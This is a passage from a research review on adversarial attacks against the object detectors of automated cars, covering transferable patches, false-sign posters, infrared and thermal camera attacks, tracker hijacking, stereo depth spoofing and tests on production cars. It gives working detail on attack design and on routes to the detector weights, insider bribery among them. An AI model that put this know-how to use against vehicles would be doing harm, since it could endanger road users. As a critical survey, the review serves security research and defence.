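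In tests on real models, adversarial examples transferred better between similar models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 models that recognise faked images, and found more transfer between models that shared a backbone or training data. *SwitchPatch* (2025) found a similar pattern in object detectors. One kind of adversarial patch designed on YOLOv3 succeeded 50% of the time on YOLOv5 and 26% on EfficientDet, which has a different architecture. Transfer between different architectures can still be substantial. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes an adversarial object designed against a YOLOv10 detector and a second model that combines several sensors. When the transformer DINO replaced YOLOv10, the object still fooled both models in 53.7% of cases.

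A transfer test can underestimate or overestimate how well attacks transfer between models. According to the deepfake study, a low success rate from one surrogate, or an average over many, can hide weaknesses that another surrogate would expose. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that a common test setting with a single surrogate can overestimate transfer. A manufacturer therefore can't conclude much if a detector survives attacks designed on one public model.

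### From inverted images to an attack

An attacker could reconstruct images from a detector by model inversion, train a surrogate on them, design a perturbation on the surrogate and apply it to the target.

| Step | What researchers have shown for detectors | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Invert the target | Works on research models, including one trained on driving images | Works on a production car's detector |
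| Train a surrogate on the images | Works well enough to restore much of the accuracy | Gives the surrogate gradients similar to the target's |
| Design a perturbation | Works on detectors trained on real photographs | Works as well on a surrogate trained on inverted images |
| Apply it to the target | Transfers between public detectors | Transfers from such a surrogate to its target |

No one seems to have published a test of the whole chain on a detector. There is good evidence that a surrogate can be trained on inverted images, since a student trained on DIODE's best unlabelled images scored 86% as high as it did when trained on the original photographs. The student also learns to match the target's outputs, which should help to align the two models' gradients. But inverted images can contain patterns that only neural networks recognise, and it is unclear whether learning from these would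 help or hurt the transfer of attacks to the target.

The chain is also of limited use because all the published detector inversions need the complete network, and anyone who has that can design the perturbation on the target itself, without a surrogate. Inversion would become more useful if it worked through queries alone. For models other than detectors, InverseNet, an earlier method cited in *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), already combines model extraction with inversion of training data.

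Inversion could also help an attacker who has the weights of an old version but can only query the new one. Images reconstructed from the old detector could include the cones and unusual signs missing from the attacker's collection, and the new detector might well respond to them. This approach would address MEAOD's problem with rare classes, but it is untested.

### Which route an attacker would choose

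The easiest option is to download a public detector and use it as the surrogate. This requires no contact with the car, so the manufacturer cannot notice, and a desktop graphics card is enough. These advantages probably make it the most common choice. However, the attack is likely to be weaker than one designed on the car's own detector. Attacks designed on other models, for example, did much less damage to DINO than attacks that used DINO's own gradients.

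A copy trained on the target's outputs should usually be a better surrogate, and training it takes modest computing power. The main obstacle is access, so this route is most plausible where a supplier offers the same detector through an online service or a development kit, or where the attacker has already broken into a car's computer.

Breaking into the computer takes expertise that few people have, but not necessarily expensive tools. Računalniške novice's *Students bypass advanced protection of Tesla cars* (2023) puts the cost of the TU Berlin team's tools at about 600 euros, which presumably leaves out the Autopilot computer and the researchers' time. An attacker who then managed to decrypt the weights could design attacks against every car that runs the same version. Recovering the weights from a chip's electromagnetic emissions currently looks much less practical because it needs laboratory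 equipment and millions of measurements. Nobody has recovered a complete trained network of realistic size this way.

The manufacturer's engineers, the supplier of the camera system and any contractor who adapts the network to the chip may already hold the unencrypted weights. They may also have the training code, the class list and the software that prepares the images, all of which an outsider would have to reconstruct. For a criminal group or a state, bribing or planting one such person could be easier than defeating the hardware. However, few people have this access, and access logs could identify whoever copied the weights. The EU has assessed the risks from vehicle suppliers separately.

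Test laboratories often receive only the finished vehicle, so they have no more access to the weights than an owner does. A laboratory that computes gradients for its tests needs either the weights or a way to run the tests on the manufacturer's machines. Running them there would avoid creating another copy that could be stolen. A stolen copy remains useful after the manufacturer updates the detector. It would no longer give exact gradients, but it would probably share much of its design and training data with the new version, making it a better surrogate than most public models.

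## Attacks that reach the detector through the camera

An attacker beside the road can put up a poster, stick a pattern on a sign or vehicle, or shine a light, which the camera then records along with everything else in view. Most of the faint changes described so far would be lost in this process, because a difference of two brightness levels between neighbouring pixels can disappear in the print, in the blur of the lens or when the software resizes the frame. Physical attacks therefore usually abandon the limit of a few levels per pixel and make large changes within a small area. An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one visible area, such as a printed sticker.

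Distance, viewing angle, light and the camera's own processing change how even a bold pattern appears to the detector. If an object one metre wide spans 100 pixels at a distance of 10 metres, a poster 60 centimetres square covers 120 by 120 pixels at 5 metres but only 20 by 20 at 30 metres. Seen from 60 degrees to one side, the poster also looks half as wide. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested posters in light ranging from about 80 lux at night to 18,000 lux in sunshine. The camera then adjusts exposure, colour and contrast. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, point out that many of these processing steps are proprietary, so an attacker can't calculate exactly how they will change a pattern.

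### Optimising over many views

The usual remedy is to design the pattern for a whole range of views at once. Let *p* be the pattern, *x* a scene, and *t* one set of conditions, such as a certain distance, angle and brightness. If *t*(*x*, *p*) is the image that results, the attacker solves

minimise E[ *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*, *p*)), *y*\*) ] over *p*,

where *y*\* is the output the attacker wants, such as an empty list of boxes, and E is the average over all conditions *t* in the chosen range. This is called expectation over transformation. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, credit it to a 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues.

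The software can't try every view, so it draws a few at random for each step and averages their losses, along with their gradients if it uses them. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) drew four views per step, rotating them by up to 15 degrees and changing their size by up to 10% and their brightness by up to 20%. Zimmer and colleagues based their ranges on road geometry. They allowed for perspective shifts of up to 35 degrees, slightly crooked signs, motion blur, and signs as small as 18 by 18 pixels.

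Averaging over several views can change which pattern an attacker chooses. For example, pattern A might lower a pedestrian's confidence score to 0.1 in one view but leave it at 0.8 in three others, for an average of 0.625, while pattern B lowers it to 0.4 in all four. An attacker who optimised for the first view alone would choose A, but averaging favours B, which hides the pedestrian in every view at a threshold of 0.5. Averaging can also favour a pattern that fails in some views. Pattern C, with scores of 0.1 in three views and 0.9 in the fourth, has an average of 0.3 and would be chosen over B, but the detector would still find the pedestrian in the fourth view.

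The attacker also has to choose the range of conditions over which to optimise the pattern. If the range is narrow, the pattern may fail outside it, but Zimmer and colleagues warn that overly complex transformations make a working pattern hard to find.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Two further terms often join the average loss. One discourages colours that a printer reproduces badly. Ji and colleagues scale colour values to lie between −1 and 1 and add the penalty

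*L*(colour) = average of max(0, |*p*(*i*)| − 0.75),

taken over all the values in the patch. A value of 0.5 costs nothing and a value of 0.9 costs 0.15. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this keeps most values between 32 and 223, which avoids the extremes that print inaccurately. Another common choice, the non-printability score, penalises colours outside the set that a printer can produce.

The other term is the total variation, the same sum of differences between neighbouring pixels that DIODE uses to smooth its images. Fine detail disappears first with distance, so a pattern that depends on it would work only at close range. Smoothness can also help in digital tests, before the patch is printed. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, ran such a test with the term removed. The mAP of Faster R-CNN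 under attack rose from 29.3 to 37.8, so the rougher patch was much weaker against that detector. The scores of two other detectors changed by less than 1.5 points.

### Patches on signs and vehicles

Zhu and colleagues (April 2026) wanted a patch that would work on detectors the attacker had never used. They optimised a single patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, then tested it on SSD as well. In the digital tests, they pasted the patch onto the centre of each object in COCO photographs. The table gives each detector's mAP.

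| Patch on the objects | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| AdvPatch, an earlier method, designed on YOLOv5 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues' patch | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

The grey patch is an important control because covering the middle of an object makes it harder to detect, whatever the patch's pattern. On SSD, the new patch lowered the score by 25 points more than the grey one. The method also adjusts how much each detector counts during optimisation, but this contributed little, as the scores rose by less than 0.4 points without it.

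The physical evidence is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues placed patches on trucks in a driving simulator and photographed printed patches indoors and outdoors. They show pictures in which detectors miss people and vehicles, and call the success rates consistently high, but don't report the rates, distances or numbers of trials for these tests. The paper is good evidence that a patch can transfer between detectors in edited photographs, but it only illustrates what happens on a street.

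Gupta and Passerone describe three other attacks. A printed patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from YOLOv3, and posters on the road surface made 3D detectors report objects that weren't there. ShapeShifter, an early attack, averaged over views to make Faster R-CNN mislabel stop signs.

### Pictures that a detector mistakes for signs

Ma and colleagues created pictures that a detector recognises as traffic signs but most people do not. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, without touching a real sign. Their method, DiffSign, starts with the image generator Stable Diffusion and a description of a sign with an important feature replaced, such as the word "STOP" replaced by a ghost. It then adjusts the generator's inputs to minimise two losses. The first falls as the detector's confidence in the target sign rises, and reaches zero once the confidence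 passes the detection threshold. The second measures how poorly the picture matches the altered part of the description, which keeps the original feature from reappearing.

The attack uses pictures that the detector recognises as stop signs but most people don't. When Ma and colleagues removed only the word from generated stop signs, 19% of viewers still recognised a stop sign, but the detector did so in 82% of images. Removing the red colour reduced the detector's rate to 69%, and removing the octagonal shape reduced it to 62%. In a separate survey of 121 people, 21% thought the finished pictures contained a real sign, while 90% thought so when shown a genuine one.

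For the outdoor tests, Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, at several angles. YOLOv5, the detector used to design the pictures, reported the false sign in 83.3% of video frames on average. It reported the false 5 km/h speed limit in 97% to 99% of frames in sun, cloud and darkness. For the false stop sign, the rate was 85.4% in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, when it was particularly low at longer distances.

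They also ran other detectors on footage of the false stop sign, filmed straight on in sunshine. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each detector reported a stop sign.

| Distance | YOLOv5 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10–15 m | 80 | 93 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| 15–20 m | 99 | 44 | 87 | 100 | 96 |
| 20–25 m | 97 | 32 | 41 | 100 | 100 |
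| 25–30 m | 81 | 17 | 62 | 100 | 97 |

All five detectors reported the sign in every frame at close range, but their results differed widely beyond 15 metres. Ma and colleagues suggest that YOLOv4 is worse at detecting small objects. If so, that weakness made it harder to fool at a distance, but would also have made it miss many real signs there. Being closer doesn't always help the attacker. The false speed limit fooled Faster R-CNN in every frame between 5 and 15 metres but in only 53% of frames within 5 metres.

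DiffSign transfers to other detectors much better than SIB, an earlier method that optimises individual pixels. In digital tests, SIB's false stop sign succeeded 98.6% of the time on YOLOv3, the detector it was designed on, but at most 7% of the time on six of seven others. DiffSign averaged 82.7% across all eight. Ma and colleagues say they don't fully understand why pictures from a generator transfer so well.

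### Patterns around the edge of a sign

A sticker across the middle of a speed limit sign is easy to notice. Ji and colleagues changed only a thin ring along the sign's edge, covering less than a tenth of the image on average, and matched its colour and texture to the surroundings. They attacked classifiers, which identify a sign from a cropped picture, so the attack doesn't show that a detector would fail to find the sign.

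To test the attack physically, the researchers printed whole pictures of altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. They took 18 photographs of each type of sign in daylight. The classifier used to design the patterns mislabelled 78.3% of the photographs, and three other classifiers mislabelled between 43.3% and 51.7%. All four had labelled the unaltered prints correctly.

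Success fell as the phone moved away, even over this short range. The prints were small, so these distances are equivalent to longer distances for a larger sign. A sign 20 centimetres wide at 1.5 metres looks as large as one 60 centimetres wide at 4.5 metres. But a car has to read signs from much farther away, where a thin ring may cover only a pixel or two. Ji and colleagues had chosen the patterns that transferred best in digital tests, so the results for the three other classifiers are probably better than an average pattern would achieve.

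### Infrared light on a sign

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Zimmer and colleagues used this light to project a pattern onto a traffic sign with an infrared lamp and a printed transparent film. The sign looks normal to a driver, but a camera without an infrared filter records a pattern of lighter and darker squares. They argue that many car cameras lack this filter because it would make the cameras work less well in the dark.

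An attacker needs only the model's scores to search for a pattern. The software rearranges some of the squares at random, keeps the new arrangement if the loss falls, and repeats. In digital tests with little ambient light, hiding a sign from YOLOv8 or Faster R-CNN took fewer than five attempts on average. Patterns designed using one detector hid the sign from the other about 93% of the time.

The physical tests used ten patterns for each of five aims. The first four aims concern a classifier that names a cropped sign, and only the last concerns a detector. The column for a still camera gives the percentage of the ten patterns that worked outdoors. The other columns give the percentage of video frames in which the attack worked as a car approached from 30 metres.

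| Aim | Still camera | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a speed limit as a lower one | 90 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Read a speed limit as a higher one | 80 | 93.7 | 90.0 |
| Read a stop sign as a speed limit | 100 | 96.3 | 84.5 |
| Read any sign as a different one | 100 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Hide the sign from the detector | 100 | 79.8 | 85.7 |

These are among the most detailed published results from a moving car, but they come from favourable conditions. In the still-camera tests, the light on the sign averaged about 1,000 lux, a seventh of what Ma and colleagues measured on a cloudy day. The lamp has less effect in sunlight. In simulations of the first aim, the success rate fell from 96% at 10 lux to 41% at 4,000 lux, so the attack seems best suited to dusk, night or deep shade. Zimmer and colleagues also evaluated cropped frames from the drives, which leaves out some of the difficulty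 of finding a small sign in a whole street scene.

### Light and heat aimed at the camera

Patches and projected patterns exploit what a network has learned, so the attacker needs the target model or a surrogate. Other attacks exploit how a camera forms an image. They need no gradients, and they can affect everything that uses the camera, whichever detector the car runs. Retraining the detector doesn't remove the cause. But these attacks depend on the type of camera, so one that works on one design may not affect another.

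Domeke and colleagues used a pulsing lamp to attack high dynamic range (HDR) cameras, which combine exposures of different lengths to capture both bright and dark areas. Many of these cameras take the exposures one after another and rely on the light staying the same. If a pulse falls within the long exposure but misses the short one, the software has to merge two images taken under different light. On a home security camera, a steady light raised the median brightness of the image from 11 to 68, while a pulsed light lowered it to 9. Other cameras produced glare or a brighter image. A camera that wasn't using HDR also darkened severely in more than a quarter of frames, so merging exposures probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

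Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software openpilot, in a parked car with the lamp 3 metres in front of the camera. In 23 of 100 frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. The areas around a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter, with glare nearby. They say these results don't establish that object detection failed. In their simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and daylight almost eliminated it.

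Heat can have a similar effect on thermal cameras, which some automated vehicles use to find people at night. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) describes three weaknesses in how these cameras process images, one of which is that a hot object can reduce the contrast in the rest of the scene. Suppose a camera spreads temperatures from 10 to 40 °C evenly over 256 levels of grey. A pedestrian 5 degrees warmer than the background then stands out by about 43 levels. If the camera stretches its scale to include a heat source at 200 °C, the same pedestrian stands out by only about 7. Thermal cameras normally use a less even scale to prevent this, but Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that the scale becomes nearly even in scenes with widely varying temperatures.

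The second weakness is in calibration. Every few minutes, the camera corrects each pixel for drift, and a warm shape in view during the correction can leave a false image that appears minutes after the source is gone. The third is in the optics, where strong heat produces ghost images much like lens flare.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested three thermal cameras with YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN. The contrast weakness cut mAP for pedestrians by up to 50%, and by 45% for models that combine thermal and ordinary images. In drives at up to 40 km/h, the detectors missed pedestrians up to 100% of the time, and attempts to create false obstacles succeeded up to 91% of the time. Changes to the camera's signal processing reduced the 50% loss to 4%, which suggests that the fault lay in the processing rather than in what the detectors had learned.

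Aaryan and Zhou (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, distinguish attacks on a thermal camera's processing from attacks that place hot and cold patterns in the scene, the thermal equivalent of a patch. In one study they review, a board of small light bulbs lowered YOLOv3's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded infrared video. An attacker using such patterns needs to know less about the camera but must have more control over the scene.

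Some attacks combine both approaches. Infrared projection needs both a pattern designed using a model and a camera without an infrared filter. Gupta and Passerone describe another, GhostStripe, which lights a traffic sign with flickering LEDs. Because many cameras record a frame row by row, the flicker produces coloured stripes that appear only in the image and make the recognition system misread the sign.

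### How success changes closer to real driving

The strongest results tend to come from the easiest test conditions. Zhu and colleagues scored their attack on edited photographs, Ji and colleagues used still photographs of small prints, and Domeke and colleagues ran their vehicle test from a parked car. Only the infrared and thermal studies report detector results at known driving speeds, and neither went above 40 km/h. Zimmer and colleagues stopped at 30 km/h for safety reasons. Ma and colleagues filmed over realistic distances and tried their posters on two production cars, which displayed the false signs in nearly all runs.

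Attacks usually succeed less often as conditions become more realistic, but the decline is uneven. Infrared patterns that always hid a sign from a still camera failed in 14% to 20% of frames from a moving car, though they worked slightly better at 30 km/h than at 10 km/h. Zimmer and colleagues attribute such fluctuations to small differences in the car's path and to changes over the hours of testing. Darkness almost halved the success rate of the false stop sign but made no real difference to that of the false speed limit. The success rate of Ji and colleagues' edge patterns fell by more than a third on a different model, while DiffSign's pictures fooled some unfamiliar detectors more often than the one used to design them. A single "physical" success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the distance, the light and the detector.

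Most of these figures also count frames, which are not independent trials. A car at 30 km/h covers 30 metres in 3.6 seconds, while a camera recording 30 frames per second captures 108 frames. If an attack hides a sign in 85.7% of them, the detector still finds it in about 15, which might be enough for the car to register the sign. Making the car register a false sign is easier. Even at night, the false stop sign appeared in almost half the frames, which may be far more than the driving software needs to react.

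## From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

An attack that hides a stop sign in most frames may not change how a car drives, while a false obstacle that lasts half a second can make the car brake hard. A tracker, planning software, often a second kind of sensor and sometimes a map sit between the detector and the brakes, and each can absorb the detector's error or make it worse.

### Tracking over many frames

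The tracker keeps a running estimate of each object's position and velocity, called a track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common design. A Kalman filter predicts where each object should be in the next frame, and the tracker matches the new boxes to these predictions by their overlap. The filter then combines each prediction with the matching box to update the track.

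Two thresholds control which objects are on the list. The tracker creates a track only after detecting an object in several consecutive frames, and deletes it only after a longer run of frames without a match. Jia and colleagues cite recommended settings of 0.2 seconds for creation and 2 seconds for deletion, which are 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. With these settings, an attacker has to fool the detector ten times as long to erase an object as to invent one.

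Suppose a tracker drops an object after 10 missed frames, and an attack hides a pedestrian in 90% of frames. If the frames were independent, the probability of 10 misses in a row would be 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. At 20 frames per second, 10 frames last half a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 6.9 metres in that time, while the tracker still has the pedestrian on its list.

The figure of 0.35 applies to a single stretch of 10 frames, and a longer approach gives the attacker more chances. Over two seconds, or 40 frames, the probability of at least one run of 10 misses is about 94%. A tracker that allows more consecutive misses is much harder to defeat. With a limit of 60 frames, the probability of missing a given 60 in a row is 0.2% for an attack that succeeds 90% of the time, and only 30% for one that succeeds 98% of the time.

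Real frames are not independent, however. Neighbouring frames show the scene from almost the same distance and angle, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. Suppose an attack succeeds in 90 of 100 frames. If the detector finds the pedestrian in every tenth frame, the longest gap is 9 frames and the tracker never drops the track. If all 10 detections come at the end, when the car is close, the gap is 90 frames and the track disappears early. Whether the car would stop therefore can't be determined from the 90% success rate alone.

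### Attacks that exploit the tracker's predictions

Jia and colleagues developed an attack that exploits the tracker's persistence. It replaces an object's box with one shifted slightly to the side, rather than only hiding the object. The shifted box still overlaps the tracker's prediction, so the tracker accepts it and calculates a false sideways velocity.

For example, suppose a parked car stands 3 metres to the right of a vehicle's path, and the attack shifts its box 0.3 metres towards the path in one frame. At 30 frames per second, that implies a speed of 9 metres per second. If the filter sets the track's speed to a fifth of that, the track drifts at 1.8 metres per second and moves 3.6 metres in the two seconds before the tracker deletes it, which takes it into the vehicle's path. The car's box returns to its correct position in the next frame, but it may no longer match the drifting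 track, and the tracker takes 6 frames to create a new one.

Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 clips of recorded driving, using YOLOv3 and full access to its weights. Attacking three consecutive frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the object. The attack could make a parked car seem to cut in, or a car ahead seem to leave the lane. The false cut-in looks more dangerous, because the false track can last two seconds. When the car ahead seems to leave the lane, it is missing for only 0.2 seconds after the attack stops, and a planner might not react in that time. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. The researchers altered video frames digitally and did not connect the tracker to a planner, so the effect on a moving vehicle is an inference.

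### Other sensors, maps and planning

Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) don't depend on the colours of a printed pattern. How much they help depends on how the software combines the sensors. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the camera in 90% of frames, and the lidar misses the pedestrian in 5% for unrelated reasons. The car then misses the pedestrian in 4.5% of frames if a report from either sensor is enough, and in 90.5% if both must agree. But the first rule accepts every false object from either sensor, while the second removes most of them, so neither rule is best against both attacks that hide objects and attacks that create false ones.

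An attacker can also target several sensors at once. Li, Liu and colleagues cite such an attack on a system that combines sensors. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, expect cross-checks with lidar to make attacks harder but don't consider these checks a fundamental defence.

These sensors help little with reading the wording on a traffic sign. A map can supply a permanent speed limit that the camera misses, but it may not include a temporary one. Many production cars may not check the camera's reading against another source at all. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, looked at the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer sign recognition and found no mention of any source except the camera for 12 of them.

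Planning software can make a detection error harmless. Li, Liu and colleagues give the example of a detector that misses a car in the next lane or labels it as a pedestrian, which may not change the planned path. Planning can also fail when detection works. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined DiffusionDrive, a network trained to turn camera images into a driving path, in simulated encounters with road users on a collision course. In 95.9% of the episodes that ended in a collision, the network had detected the other road user. The tests included no attempt to deceive the detector, so they show only that a correct detection doesn't guarantee a safe manoeuvre.

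Attackers can also target the planned path directly. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes patches designed to make planning networks choose unsafe paths. Across recorded drives, one fixed patch raised the share of DiffusionDrive's plans with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. Testing the detector might not reveal this weakness, because the patch need not make it miss an object.

In a car that only assists its driver, the driver is a further safeguard but needs time to react. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could react.

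### Stop signs in a complete driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues asked whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. Their system model covers the driving software, including tracking, planning and control; the vehicle, including how hard it can brake and where its camera is mounted; and the situation, including the speed limit, the position of the sign and the violation the attacker wants to cause.

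They tested five combinations of three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and four detectors. They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them outdoors from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. A driving simulator then randomly dropped detections to match the measured rates. The simulated car used a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from openpilot. It approached each sign ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

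None of the attacks caused a violation, although they hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average. The car must be tracking the sign when it reaches its minimum braking distance, which is *v*² / (2*a*) for a speed *v* and a deceleration *a*. At 30 mph and 6 m/s², that is 15 metres. YOLOv3 still detected SIB's altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, far too often for the tracker to drop it.

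The best average success rate, 71.2% for RP2 on YOLOv2, also overstates the attack's effect. The average weights all nine distance ranges equally, and in the five beyond 20 metres YOLOv2 never detected the unaltered sign either. Its miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged the same way, was 66%. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

Earlier simulations in *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on driving software, had similar results. RP2 and SIB caused no violations, and a third attack worked only at 10 mph.

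### What the redesigned attack achieved

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the complete system. Earlier methods gave equal weight to every size the sign could have in the image, but a car spends much more time at distances where the sign looks small. If the sign is 25 pixels wide at 40 metres, the car has to drive 20 metres before the sign is 50 pixels wide, but only 5 metres for it to grow from 100 pixels to 200. The number of frames at each size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*², and the redesigned attack weights the sizes in that proportion. It also ignores distances too short for the car to stop or too long for the detector to find the sign.

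The table gives the percentage of simulated runs in which the car ran the sign. The original attacks scored 0% in all six cases. The researchers left out speeds at which the car also ran unaltered signs.

| Redesigned attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 100 | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 40 | 100 | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 10 | 80 | 100 |

The average is about 72%. The new size proportions alone gave about 20%, and the new distance range alone gave about 28%. Higher speeds favoured the attacker because the car had to begin braking farther away, where the patches worked better. The 10% result also required an extra smoothing term.

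The researchers tested FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with six combinations of tracker and braking. On average, the redesigned attack caused violations in 98% of runs and the original in 18%. The original attack still failed completely when the car could brake at 6 m/s². When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², which lengthens the braking distance from 20 metres to 36, the original attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. The finding that earlier attacks have no effect therefore depends partly on firm braking.

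They also tested a patterned T-shirt that hides a pedestrian, this time by adding the pattern to real footage digitally. The original pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs and the redesigned one in 82%. But the reported results include no pedestrian in ordinary clothing, so some of these collisions may reflect the detectors' normal weaknesses.

All of these results come from simulation, and the attacker knew the detector's weights. The simulator treated frames within each distance range as independent. Real misses tend to cluster, which makes long gaps in detection more likely, so some of the original attacks that scored 0% might sometimes succeed on a road.

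### Traffic signs in production cars

A carmaker's own system is a harder target because the attacker has to rely on transfer. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that altered signs could fool the recognition system of one commercial car. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested how general such results are on four of the following five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. By agreement with the manufacturers, their paper doesn't say which model was left out or which results belong to which car.

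The study reproduced three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and designed each on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both. This gave five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations of pair, attack and surrogate. Each car passed each altered sign three times, and an attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

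The attacks succeeded in only two of the 30 combinations, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs. Every attempt worked in those two and failed in the other 28, so the overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Each combination was tried only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. But 84 failures across 28 combinations are strong evidence that these attacks do not transfer reliably to production cars.

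Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that one reason is sign memory. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only on passing that spot. An ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds.

With sign memory, one good look is enough to register a sign, real or false. If a car has *n* separate chances to register a sign and an attack succeeds with probability *f* each time, then

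P(hiding a real sign) = *f*ⁿ and P(creating a false sign) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With five chances and *f* = 0.5, the results are 3% and 97%. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to attacks they had measured on research detectors. SIB's success rate fell from 87% to 45% for hiding a stop sign and reached 88% for creating a false one. On detectors the attacker had not used, the rates were 12% for hiding and 64% for the false sign. These formulas also assume independence, so their results are estimates.

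Sign memory can't explain all the results, because the car that two of the attacks fooled had it and the car that withstood every attack did not. The low test speed also favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it had many more chances to register the sign than it would on a road.

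False signs have worked much better against production cars. Ma and colleagues tested two cars, which displayed a false speed limit or children-crossing sign in 97% of runs. Both studies measured what the car displayed, not whether it slowed down. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where their false stop sign caused a needless stop in all ten runs. Earlier false signs caused no stops because the detector recognised them only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision.

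### False depth and emergency braking

Some cars estimate distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. The distance is

*Z* = *F* · *B* / *s*,

where *F* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the distance between the lenses and *s* the shift in pixels. With *F* = 500 and *B* = 0.2 metres, a shift of 5 pixels means a distance of 20 metres, and a shift of 10 pixels means 10 metres.

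To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both images. On a surface with regular stripes, several points look alike. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, the software can match a stripe to its neighbour and calculate that a car is 10 metres away when it is really 20.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) showed that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns, without machine learning. The paper traces the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. The patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer to the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. Three neural networks that estimate depth had a similar weakness, and the paper also tests the attack on a model that combines stereo images with lidar.

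In a test with a real vehicle, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. That exceeds the 0.2-second threshold for creating a track, and an emergency system that waited much longer would be useless against real obstacles. The researchers also ran the attack in a simulator at up to 40 km/h. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle at a controlled test site. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, warned that sudden braking could endanger the vehicles behind.

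Zhou (2021), in *DoubleStar*, had already used projected light to make a drone with a stereo camera detect a false obstacle half a metre away in daylight. A second lens doesn't necessarily correct an error in the first. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) reports that a scratched cover over one lens of a stereo camera distorted the combined depth estimate even though the other lens was clean.

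### Attacks on public roads

Researchers staged all of these attacks in simulators, on recorded video or with their own test vehicles. The results are evidence of what an attacker could do, but not of how often anyone has tried it on a public road.

Incident records may be a poor guide to that too. An attacker can take down a poster within minutes, and a projected pattern leaves nothing behind. The same error can occur without an attacker. Rampazzi points out that ordinary repeating objects, such as the bars of a fence, can mislead a stereo camera. An investigator looking into an unexplained emergency stop would need the original camera images to tell an attack from an accidental error, and a car that saves only its list of detected objects would not have them.

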